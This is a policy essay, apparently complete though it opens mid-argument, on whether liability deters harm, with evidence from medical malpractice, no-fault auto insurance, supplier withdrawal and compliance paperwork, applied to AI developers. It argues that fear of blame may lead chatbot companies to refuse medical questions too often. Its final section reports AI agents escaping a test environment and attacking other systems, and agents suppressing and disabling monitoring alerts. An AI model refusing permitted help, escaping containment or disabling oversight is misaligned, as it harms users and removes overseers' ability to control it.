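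Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors may have learned from the law. A doctor who learns that courts elsewhere expect a precaution may conclude that it is worth taking. This would also explain why most measures did not get worse where the law lowered its standard, since doctors who already believed in a precaution had no reason to drop it. If so, some of the improvement came from education rather than deterrence.

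This explanation also has a problem. Sage and Underhill observe that doctors' understanding of the law tends to be incomplete and does not match real differences in their risk of being sued. The new standards presumably reached most doctors indirectly, through hospitals, insurers or colleagues, but nobody has yet traced how.

A newer study suggests that standards influence which treatments doctors choose. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026) describes work by Mushinski and Zahran on vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists changed its guidance on this during the 1990s and early 2000s. Doctors in states that used a national standard were slower to adopt a new practice before it became part of that standard, and quicker afterwards. The study covers a single procedure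 and measures what doctors did, not whether patients were safer. It does show that strong standards can delay an improvement until the profession has agreed on it.

### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

Drivers face a simpler legal threat, a negligence claim from anyone they carelessly injure. Under no-fault insurance, injured people claim on their own policies regardless of who caused the crash, and the law restricts their right to sue. Massachusetts introduced the first US no-fault law in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping drivers careful, crashes should have increased in those states.

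Cohen and Dehejia (2003) estimate in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that limiting lawsuits in this way raised road deaths by about 6%. They used data from every state and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. NBER's digest of the paper, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase at about 10%.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault car insurance laws increased deaths. Landes reported in 1982 that they did. Zador and Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other teams found no significant effect. In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) studied all the states from 1968 to 1994 and found higher death rates under no-fault, even after allowing for the possibility that whatever led a state to adopt the law,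 such as an existing accident problem, also affected its death rate.

Cohen and Dehejia think the earlier studies shared a flaw. States that restricted lawsuits generally also made insurance compulsory, which can itself affect how people drive. Newly insured drivers stand to lose less in a crash and may take less care. Those who stay uninsured are now breaking the law and may drive more carefully to avoid attention. Studies that compare states before and after both changes cannot separate their effects.

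Cohen and Dehejia isolated the effect of insurance by studying states that made it compulsory without changing the right to sue. They found that insuring more drivers increased deaths. *On the Road Again*, using data from 1982 to 2006, also found higher death rates in states that raised the minimum amount of cover a driver must buy. Both results fit the theory that liability makes drivers more careful, since insurance shifts the cost of a crash away from the person who could have prevented it.

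No-fault laws can lead to more deaths even though they mostly removed the threat of being sued over smaller injuries. No-fault states still allow lawsuits over serious injuries, and a death would normally count as one. But a driver who speeds or looks at a phone cannot choose how bad the crash will be, so drivers who worry less about small claims may take risks that end up killing someone.

New Zealand and Quebec went further and abolished these lawsuits. According to Engstrom, some researchers found marked increases in road deaths there, but she considers the evidence as a whole mixed because other studies of American states found no effect. The stricter bans are a stronger test, but each involves one place and one date, so any other change in driving at the time could distort the result. On balance, the evidence suggests a modest increase in deaths when drivers cannot be sued. Even a modest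 effect would be notable, because the risk of dying in a crash already gives drivers a strong reason to be careful.

### Experiments on individuals

Accident statistics cannot show why people are careful. Many people drive carefully because they think it is right, and would do so without any law. According to a Jotwell review of a laboratory study by Eisenberg and Engel, only experiments can separate the effect of the legal threat from motives like this.

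*Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) surveyed more than 700 first-year law students, most of whom had barely begun studying injury law. It asked how likely they were to take various risks, such as letting house guests use a boat without life jackets. Each student was randomly assigned to be told that there would be no legal consequences, that they might face a criminal fine, that they might be sued and have to pay for any injury, or nothing about the law.

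Students who read that they might be sued were about as willing to take risks as students who read that nothing would happen to them. Students who read that they might face a criminal fine were less willing.

Goldberg, reviewing a draft in Jotwell, objects to the survey's wording. Students told they might be sued also read that there were no "laws or rules against" the activity, so they could have thought the law permitted the risk as long as they paid for any damage. Real negligence law forbids careless conduct. The survey may therefore have tested the effect of a fee for causing harm, with no suggestion that causing it was wrong.

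Other reasons for caution are that nobody in the survey stood to lose money, and people may not do with a real boat what they predict they would. The description also gave no odds of being sued. Students who thought an accident unlikely could dismiss the lawsuit as unlikely too, but they may have expected the fine to apply whether or not anyone got hurt. If so, the survey fits the malpractice evidence fairly well, since in both cases an unlikely payment had little influence.

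*Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports a later experiment that used real money. More than 200 people made decisions that could harm others, under rules that held a group responsible for the damage. Some group rules deterred people no better than having no liability, and some encouraged them to join in with as many others as possible. One way this can happen is that the group splits the damages. If a person gains $10 by harming someone and must pay the full $30 of damage, they lose money. If four people each gain $10 and split the $30, each pays $7.50 and comes out ahead. Laboratory stakes are small, but the problem is relevant to AI companies because several of them often contribute to one harm.

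### What the evidence implies about the five conditions

Most of this research examines people who pay little for their mistakes. Injuries caused by doctors rarely lead to a payout, and insurers cover the payouts that do occur. A cap on damages only slightly weakens this already weak threat, so if a cap changes little, that doesn't show that a strong threat would fail. Drivers may respond more than doctors because car insurers commonly raise a driver's premium after a crash, so the driver pays part of the bill. The evidence on compulsory insurance is consistent with this explanation.

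Individual doctors also have limited control over many risks. Sage and Underhill cite decades of research that traces medical errors more often to the way hospitals organise care than to one person's inattention. A surgeon can count the instruments carefully, but the hospital decides how many nurses are on duty and whether anyone checks the count. Sage and Underhill report that Mello and colleagues therefore favour holding hospitals primarily responsible. Hospitals also increasingly insure themselves, so they keep more of the savings when they prevent injuries. The studies have mostly examined doctors who buy their own insurance, so the case for hospital liability is still based more on theory than on evidence. AI developers and deployers resemble the hospital more than the doctor, since they are organisations that can change a whole system.

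Doctors care about their patients, and drivers can be hurt in their own crashes, so both have reasons to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. This helps explain why removing that threat has such small effects. A company faces no physical danger when its AI agent harms a stranger, so liability could have a larger effect there, as Weil expects, but nobody has measured it.

The results on standards are directly relevant to Choi's proposal to judge AI developers by the customs of their profession. Frakes and Jena's model suggests that higher damages would do little to improve a custom that is too lax. Holding doctors to a national standard helped because better practice already existed elsewhere in the country, and courts could point to it. A court could do the same for AI if some developers were clearly safer than others. If they all had the same gap in their testing, the court would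 have to find its standard outside the industry.

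## When does fear of being sued lead to waste or withdrawal?

Malpractice lawsuits seem to have had only a modest effect on patient safety, but they could still change what doctors do. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need, or refuse to operate on someone who is likely to do badly. Researchers call both responses defensive medicine. They use "assurance behaviour" for extra tests, treatments and referrals, and "avoidance behaviour" for turning away risky patients or giving up risky procedures.

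In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits (Newswise, *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*). Of the 824 doctors, 93% reported practising defensive medicine (HealthDay, *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*).

That figure includes doctors who do it only occasionally, so it is a poor measure of how much medicine is defensive. It also dates from a time when doctors who wanted relief from lawsuits had a reason to stress the waste that lawsuits cause. At the state's largest insurer, a general surgeon's premium had risen from $33,684 in 2000 to $72,518 in 2003, and several other insurers had left. Even a candid doctor may not know how much fear contributed to a decision, since the same scan can reassure both patient and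 doctor and also help defend against a lawsuit. The medical review *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that purely defensive care makes up only 2.9% of hospital inpatient costs, and somewhat defensive care another 10.1%.

Comparing places avoids the problem of self-report. Emergency departments admit more patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims are more common, according to *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*. But those places may differ in many other ways, so a better test would compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue.

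### Soldiers who cannot sue their doctors

Military hospitals provide such a test. Under a 1950 court ruling, active-duty patients cannot sue over care there, but retirees and soldiers' families can. All three groups can sue over care in civilian hospitals that treat them under contract with the military.

In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these rules to estimate what doctors do when they face no threat of a lawsuit. The table illustrates the method with invented figures for the average cost of a hospital stay.

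| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On active duty | $9,300 (cannot sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | −$700 |
| Family member or retiree | $9,800 (can sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | −$200 |

Military hospitals might be cheaper for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so the first row alone would be misleading. Family members and retirees can sue in either place, so their $200 difference measures how much cheaper military hospitals are for those other reasons. Subtracting it from the difference in the first row leaves $500, or 5%, as the estimated effect of immunity.

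This comparison could still mislead if soldiers with serious illnesses tended to choose civilian hospitals and their families did not. Hospital closures help with this problem because they forced many nearby patients to go elsewhere. The military closed 15 of its hospitals during the 2003–2013 study period. Frakes and Gruber calculate that a closure made patients who lived within 40 miles 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at any military hospital. Soldiers who moved to a civilian hospital gained the right to sue, while their families had it all along. After the closures, soldiers' treatment became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients in the same areas, and the change came in the same year as the move.

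NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes two approaches used by Frakes and Gruber, both of which suggest that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by about 5%. Diagnostic testing fell much more, by 22%. They found no evidence that immunity led to more deaths or hospital readmissions, though they do not consider this conclusive.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For urgent conditions, where patients have less chance to shop around, Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity made treatment about 2% to 4% less intensive. When they add children and patients over 60, some of their estimates rise to around 13%. The comparison may also miss part of the effect, because military doctors treat both soldiers and their families and may carry habits from one group to the other.

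The results could be different outside the military. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering another test. Soldiers are also healthier than most patients, so skipping a test is probably less dangerous for them.

### Why immunity led to more caesareans

In childbirth, immunity had the opposite effect. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found that doctors performed more caesareans and treated mothers more intensively when the mothers could not sue. They again used hospital closures, and also compared births to the same mother, which removes any lasting differences between women. Caesareans rose by about 4%, according to MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*.

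Fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to do more in one part of medicine (assurance) and less in another (avoidance), because patients can sue them for doing too little or too much. A patient whose tumour was missed will complain that the doctor failed to order a scan, so fear of a lawsuit leads to more scans. A caesarean is major surgery and can itself cause the injury that leads to a lawsuit, so an obstetrician who worries more about that than about waiting too long will operate less.

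Avoiding caesareans may even be useful. Gruber points out that doctors effectively earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, which gives them a reason to perform too many. Fear of a lawsuit may partly offset that incentive. But this explanation fits doctors who charge by the procedure better than the salaried military doctors who performed the extra operations.

Studies of malpractice reforms also have mixed results. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that reforms reduced caesareans and other intensive delivery procedures, ten that reforms increased them, and 30 that show no effect. Two studies found that caps on damages led to fewer caesareans in lower-risk pregnancies, where an operation is less likely to be medically necessary.

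### What caps on damages do to spending

The best-known evidence of waste in civilian hospitals comes from *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996). The study used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and covered elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that directly limited liability, for example by capping damages, spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states, while deaths and complications barely changed.

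Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, adds that the savings were larger for patients with less severe heart disease, whose doctors had more discretion over how intensively to treat them. The additional treatment cost more than $500,000 for each extra patient who survived the year, which Kessler considers poor value.

Later researchers have confirmed parts of this result and contradicted others. Courtemanche and Garuccio's review of more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform shows that findings depend heavily on what researchers measure.

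| Outcome | Main findings on caps on non-economic damages |
|---|---|
| Heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions | Three of the stronger studies found reductions |
| Tests and scans | Mixed: one study found fewer X-ray orders, another found more spending on imaging |
| Medicare spending on hospital care | Two studies found no change |
| Medicare spending on doctors' and outpatient services | The same two studies found an increase |
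| Number of doctors | Several studies found an increase, others no change |

Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude from results like these that caps generally reduce the use of health care, except for tests and childbirth. They infer that some of the care doctors dropped was defensive, since patients mostly did no worse. The increase in spending on doctors' services doesn't fit this view well. One suggestion is that doctors who feel safer from lawsuits tolerate more ambiguity about treatment, and so sometimes choose a more expensive option.

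The mixed results for testing are also surprising, because needless tests are the standard example of defensive medicine and military immunity reduced testing by 22%. A likely reason is that a cap does little to reduce the time and stress of a lawsuit for doctors. In later work that supports this, Kessler and McClellan estimated that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce treatment of elderly heart patients by about 6%, and that settling claims six months sooner would cut these patients' hospital costs by 2.8%. If that is right, doctors order tests mainly to avoid the legal process, and the size of the award matters less.

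Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that the usual statistical method can distort estimates of a cap's effect. States adopted caps at different times, and the method partly compares late adopters with states that already had a cap. If the effect of a cap grows over the years, the earlier adopters are a poor benchmark. Newer methods correct for this, but few of the studies used them.

### When suppliers withdraw

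Doctors can also avoid lawsuits by working elsewhere. One study in the review found that caps on damages attracted doctors in high-risk specialties but not low-risk ones, as one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had been keeping the high-risk specialists away. A doctor who moves to another state still treats patients there, but when a company withdraws, the effects can spread to firms that nobody sued.

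In the 1980s the American company Vitek made the leading jaw implant. Surgeons later found that the implants were breaking apart and damaging bone, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implant material was a few thousand dollars.

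DuPont had told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers must rely on their own medical judgement. It was sued anyway, so it stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Other large suppliers did the same, partly because silicone breast implants had led to many similar lawsuits. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because of lawsuits.

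A supplier in this position might simply charge more. Galasso and Luo use a small model to show why that can fail. Suppose implant makers value a unit of material at anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly, after paying their own development costs. At a price p, a share 1 − p of them will buy. If each sale exposes the supplier to an expected legal cost l, and making the material costs nothing, its profit is

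(p − l)(1 − p)

which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. At l = 0.6, the price is 0.8 and only a fifth buy. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover the legal cost, and the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving if most of its sales are to other industries, as DuPont's were.

Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, since inventors might have abandoned those because they were dangerous. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing confidence in implants. Patenting of new polymers did not fall,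 even at DuPont.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't subtract the harm from any injuries those devices would have caused, so it isn't a net loss to society. But DuPont did not design the implants or test them on patients, and the only practical way it could respond to lawsuits by preventing injuries was to withhold the material. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability unless they took part in designing or producing the implant. Relative patenting of implants recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration of the law's possible effect.

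Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the decline did not spread to other types of device. Devices released during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

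Fear of being sued may have caused some of that delay. Patients' lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so company lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit. A firm that follows this advice may keep selling the more dangerous version for longer.

### Why a weak threat can cause waste

Few injured patients ever collect damages, and insurers pay most of what they do collect. Kessler argues that doctors still respond to the threat of lawsuits because insurance also covers the cost of responding. The health insurer pays for a needless scan, for example, and the doctor may even earn a fee for it.

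The earlier model of care can include this. Suppose a doctor pays only a share s of the cost of a precaution, x, and expects to bear a share q of the harm from an accident, counting the stress and lost time of a lawsuit. The doctor then minimises

s·x + q·p(x)·L

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss. If s and q are equal, the doctor makes the same choice as someone who bears every cost, because both terms shrink in proportion. If q is smaller than s, the doctor takes too little care. If q is larger than s, the doctor takes too much, even when q is tiny.

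Both errors can occur in the same appointment. Suppose a scan costs $1,000 and prevents $200 of expected harm. A doctor who bears 2% of that harm saves $4 by ordering it. If ordering it takes only $2 of the doctor's time, the doctor orders it and society loses $800. Suppose reading the patient's old records would also prevent $200 of harm, but would take $100 of the doctor's unpaid time. The doctor would again save only $4, so the doctor doesn't read them and society forgoes a net gain of $100.

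If this account is right, doctors should practice less defensive medicine when someone monitors the cost. Kessler and McClellan found some support for this in managed care, where insurers restrain spending. Among patients with less severe heart disease, limits on liability reduced defensive treatment less in areas with more managed care, probably because insurers there had already cut some of it.

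People who fear blame also generally guard against the mistake that would leave an identifiable victim. After a patient dies of a tumour, anyone can see that a scan would have helped. Nobody can easily identify the patients who waited longer because the scanner was busy with needless scans, and those patients are unlikely to sue. In childbirth, injuries from an operation are visible too, which may be why fear of lawsuits doesn't consistently increase caesareans.

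Unclear standards make this worse. Shavell showed that small errors by courts lead people to take more care than the law requires, and doctors can do this cheaply when others pay. Kessler reports that five-sixths of the cases in which patients received compensation had no evidence of negligence, so good care alone does not protect a doctor, though spending more might. The review *Defensive Medicine* describes a study in which doctors with high hospital costs had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for doctors with low costs. This comparison cannot show whether the extra spending prevented injuries or only discouraged lawsuits.

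Defensive habits can also raise the legal standard of care. In a survey of US neurosurgeons, 72% reported ordering scans solely to protect themselves. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, which reports the survey, notes that such scans gradually become standard practice, for example for back pain. Because courts judge doctors by what other doctors do, a doctor who skips a useless but customary scan takes a legal risk. Choi's proposal to judge AI developers by professional custom could have the same result if companies adopted a test that looked thorough but found nothing.

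### Where AI companies differ from doctors

Standards are also unclear for AI companies, probably more so than for doctors, because medicine has a much longer record of which precautions work. But unlike doctors, who can earn a fee for each extra test and have insurers cover it, AI companies pay for their own precautions. That gives them less reason to buy useless ones, at least when they are expensive.

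A company can still choose precautions that mainly burden users, such as refusing to answer medical questions. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a symptom is harmless, the conversation can become evidence, as in the Florida lawsuit against OpenAI. If it refuses to discuss the symptom and the person stays at home, it is much harder to prove that an answer would have helped. A company that fears blame may therefore refuse too often, like a doctor who turns away risky patients. Competition limits this because users can switch to a more helpful chatbot, but the company bears only the lost business, not the full harm to the person it failed to help.

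The implant case is relevant to companies that supply AI models to other businesses. Galasso and Luo expect that suppliers are most likely to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and their customers are small firms that could go bankrupt. They say both conditions may hold in AI and robotics. For instance, an AI developer could respond to lawsuits by refusing to serve medical start-ups while still selling to everyone else.

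But DuPont sold an ordinary material that it could not make safer for use in jaws. An AI developer can often reduce the risk in its customers' products by changing the model, as OpenAI could have done with the supermarket's recipe bot. Giving developers the exemption that Congress gave implant suppliers would remove a reason to make such changes. The exemption would suit a company that only rents out computers to run the model, since that company usually has no more influence over the chatbot's answers than DuPont had over the jaw implant's design.

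## When do AI companies answer the threat with paperwork?

An AI company that expects to pay for harm can save money by making the harm less likely or by making itself harder to blame. The cheapest way to do the second is often to keep good records, such as test reports, risk assessments or the minutes of safety meetings. If these records don't lead anyone to make the product safer, they are only defensive documentation.

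### A fix or a file

In another example with invented numbers, the earlier company's AI product has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, and the company expects to pay for such a harm half the time (q = 0.5). A $40,000 fix would halve the risk. A $20,000 file of records would not change the risk, but it would persuade some courts that the company was careful and so lower q to 0.3.

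| The company buys | Spending | Expected damages | Company's total cost | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| The fix | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | $140,000 |
| The file | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $220,000 |
| Both | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $160,000 |

The company buys only the file. The risk stays at 2%, and society is $20,000 worse off than if the company had done nothing.

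Without the file, the fix would have been worth buying. The fix saves the company $50,000 in expected damages when q is 0.5, but only $30,000 once the file has lowered q to 0.3. The file is therefore more harmful than its own cost suggests, because it also removes the company's financial reason to buy the fix.

A stronger threat can reverse the choice. If the file always lowers q by 0.2, the company does best with the file alone when q starts between 0.2 and 0.6, and does better with the fix when q starts above 0.6. If the damages doubled while q stayed at 0.5, it would buy both. So paperwork is most tempting when the threat of blame is real but fairly weak, as it was for most of the doctors in the malpractice studies.

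All this assumes that courts give weight to the file. If judges ignored it, q would stay at 0.5 and the company would buy the fix. Some advisers evidently expect records to help. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, recommends that companies using autonomous systems document their risk controls, because jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable. Following this advice also makes people safer if the controls work, but a company can document a weak control as easily as a strong one.

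A manager choosing between fixing a risk and documenting it also has a career to protect. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C.Y.A.*, asked managers in a public administration how often they had chosen an option that protected themselves over the one they thought best for the organisation. By the managers' own account, they had done so in roughly a quarter of their most important decisions. Competition should discourage some of this at AI companies. But a manager who delays a launch to install a fix hears complaints at once and gets little credit for preventing an accident, whereas one who signs a risk assessment can produce it if something goes wrong.

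### Symbolic compliance

Employment law provides the best-known evidence that courts reward employers for paperwork. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they show attention to the law whether or not they change how managers treat people.

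*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace civil rights from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated the existence of employers' compliance structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the structures worked. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them.

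Judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe directly. That is worrying for AI, because a judge cannot easily observe whether a developer tested its model hard enough. The judge may find it easier to check that a company has a safety committee than to decide whether the committee improved safety.

Krawiec (2003) argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that the problem extends well beyond employment. American law reduces the liability of companies with internal compliance programmes in fields including environmental protection, securities and health care. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and warns that the law may be encouraging companies to buy expensive programmes that achieve nothing. Her article reviews other people's research and is more than twenty years old. The lack of evidence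 also doesn't prove the programmes fail, since nobody can count the misconduct they prevented.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, allows a more direct test. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and notify applicants.

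For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. About five months after the law took effect, they found audit reports for only 18 of 391 employers and notices for 13.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so two employers using the same software can reach different answers. An employer with no report might not use hiring software at all, or it might have an unflattering audit that its lawyers advised it not to post. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

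Later searches found more audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits. This doesn't give a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many employers should have published a report.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found met the four-fifths rule, a rough benchmark in American discrimination cases. For example, if 50% of men and 35% of women pass a screening, the women's rate is 70% of the men's and misses the 80% benchmark. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private, which Wright and colleagues consider possible. Local Law 144 allows an employer that publishes a bad result to keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

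Most of these employers did not produce even the paperwork. This is consistent with the fix-or-file example, because the file there lowered the company's chance of being held responsible, whereas publishing a bad audit could raise it. A rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence of discrimination, and federal regulators had not promised employers any protection for publishing. By contrast, employers widely adopted the grievance procedures that Edelman studied, which helped them in court.

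Employers that published nothing were also unlikely to be penalized. In theory, an employer could owe up to $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day. But the city relied on complaints to find violations, and applicants had little way of knowing that software had screened them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed nothing, according to a notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so employers were safer staying silent than publishing a bad audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State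 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised to improve.

A law firm's note, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026), suggests that employers respond by having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their existing audits. Privilege generally keeps lawyer-client communications out of court. Such a review may lead an employer to correct a bad audit, but applicants and regulators may never learn what the review found.

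This research cannot show whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, but it suggests that a disclosure law can fail even to make companies disclose when doing so is riskier than staying silent.

### When records prevent harm

Some records prevent harm because a company has to run a test to produce them. Suppose the company doesn't know about the fix, and the earlier $20,000 test has a 50% chance of revealing it. At q = 0.5, knowing about the fix would save the company $10,000 a year, so the test is worth only $5,000 to the company, which won't run it because it costs more than that. If the law requires the test, the company may discover the fix and buy it.

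A test result can also make inaction harder to defend. If ignoring a written warning would raise q to 0.8, the company's expected damages without the fix are $160,000 a year. If it buys the fix and q is 0.5, its total cost after the test falls to $90,000. But because the result can be used as evidence against the company, it has a reason to avoid testing when the test is voluntary. Ramakrishnan raises this problem about negligence law.

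The result also has to reach someone who can act on it. An engineer's warning does little good if only the legal department reads it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to prevent this by having developers name the people who own, monitor, oversee and check each serious risk. Developers must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

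Research on employers gives some support to this approach. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Workplaces that made particular people or committees responsible for diversity later had more women and Black people in management. Diversity training and manager evaluations did much less. The employers weren't assigned these measures at random, so those that appointed someone may have been more committed to change.

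Outside auditors can check whether records are true, but how well this works depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

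An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the developers choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat plants did, the auditors will have a similar reason to be lenient.

Auditors also need access to the systems they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to examine hiring software and what evidence to collect. But most employers rent the software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the model or its training data. A developer such as OpenAI has its own models and test logs and could let an auditor examine them. An auditor who only confirms that a safety policy exists would just add paperwork, but one who can run tests or compare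 the policy with the logs might find a danger the developer missed.

### Legal defences for following a framework

Lawmakers can explicitly reward record-keeping by giving companies a legal defence if they follow a framework. The immunity Haykel describes goes furthest. The argument for it is that companies that didn't fear lawsuits would be fully open about their practices, so others could spot problems before they cause harm.

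The effect depends on what a company must do to earn the defence. If the $20,000 file alone gave the company in the example complete immunity, it would buy the file and ignore the fix. If the defence required both, the company would pay $60,000 for the two and owe no damages, which is less than the $90,000 it would pay with the fix alone. It would therefore make the fix, which would halve the risk.

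Even then, the company would have no financial reason to go further. If someone discovered a $1,000 measure that halved the remaining risk, an immune company would save nothing by adopting it until the framework required it. This is a serious problem in a field where the best methods change every few months. Ordinary negligence law also stops rewarding extra care at some point, but when a cheap new precaution appears, a court can raise the standard without waiting for a committee to revise the framework.

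In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. To qualify, a developer would mainly have to publish documents about how the model works and where it fails. Those documents might help a doctor avoid a mistake, but the developer could keep the protection without fixing the failures it disclosed.

Texas passed an AI law that year with a defence for companies that discover their own violations, for instance through testing or internal review under a recognised framework. This comes closer to rewarding companies for looking for violations. One accepted framework comes from NIST, whose general guidance is so open-ended that two companies could both follow it and end up with very different levels of safety.

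A framework defence works best when experts know which precautions matter and an outsider can verify them. Neither condition generally holds for the most capable AI models, so giving their developers complete immunity looks premature. A weaker rule would presume that a company following the framework had been careful, but let a victim rebut this by showing that the company ignored a danger it knew about. That would preserve some of the threat of liability, though it might also discourage companies from looking for dangers.

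### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after AI agents it was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. No court has ruled on the claims. The case shows how a company's safety documents can be used against it, and how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a company has been candid.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI assured the public of secure, well-monitored testing and then failed to follow its own policies, including the Preparedness Framework, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the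 plan called for.

A safety policy therefore protects a company less reliably than the file in the example. It may help the company look careful, but it also gives the state's lawyers a list of promises to check. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

California's evidence also includes research findings that OpenAI could have kept to itself. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state cites two recent OpenAI publications. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts from monitoring and disable it. In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

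Other companies face a similar risk. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing the most advanced AI. Their complaint quotes warnings by the companies' executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). An executive who reads these two complaints might say less in public.

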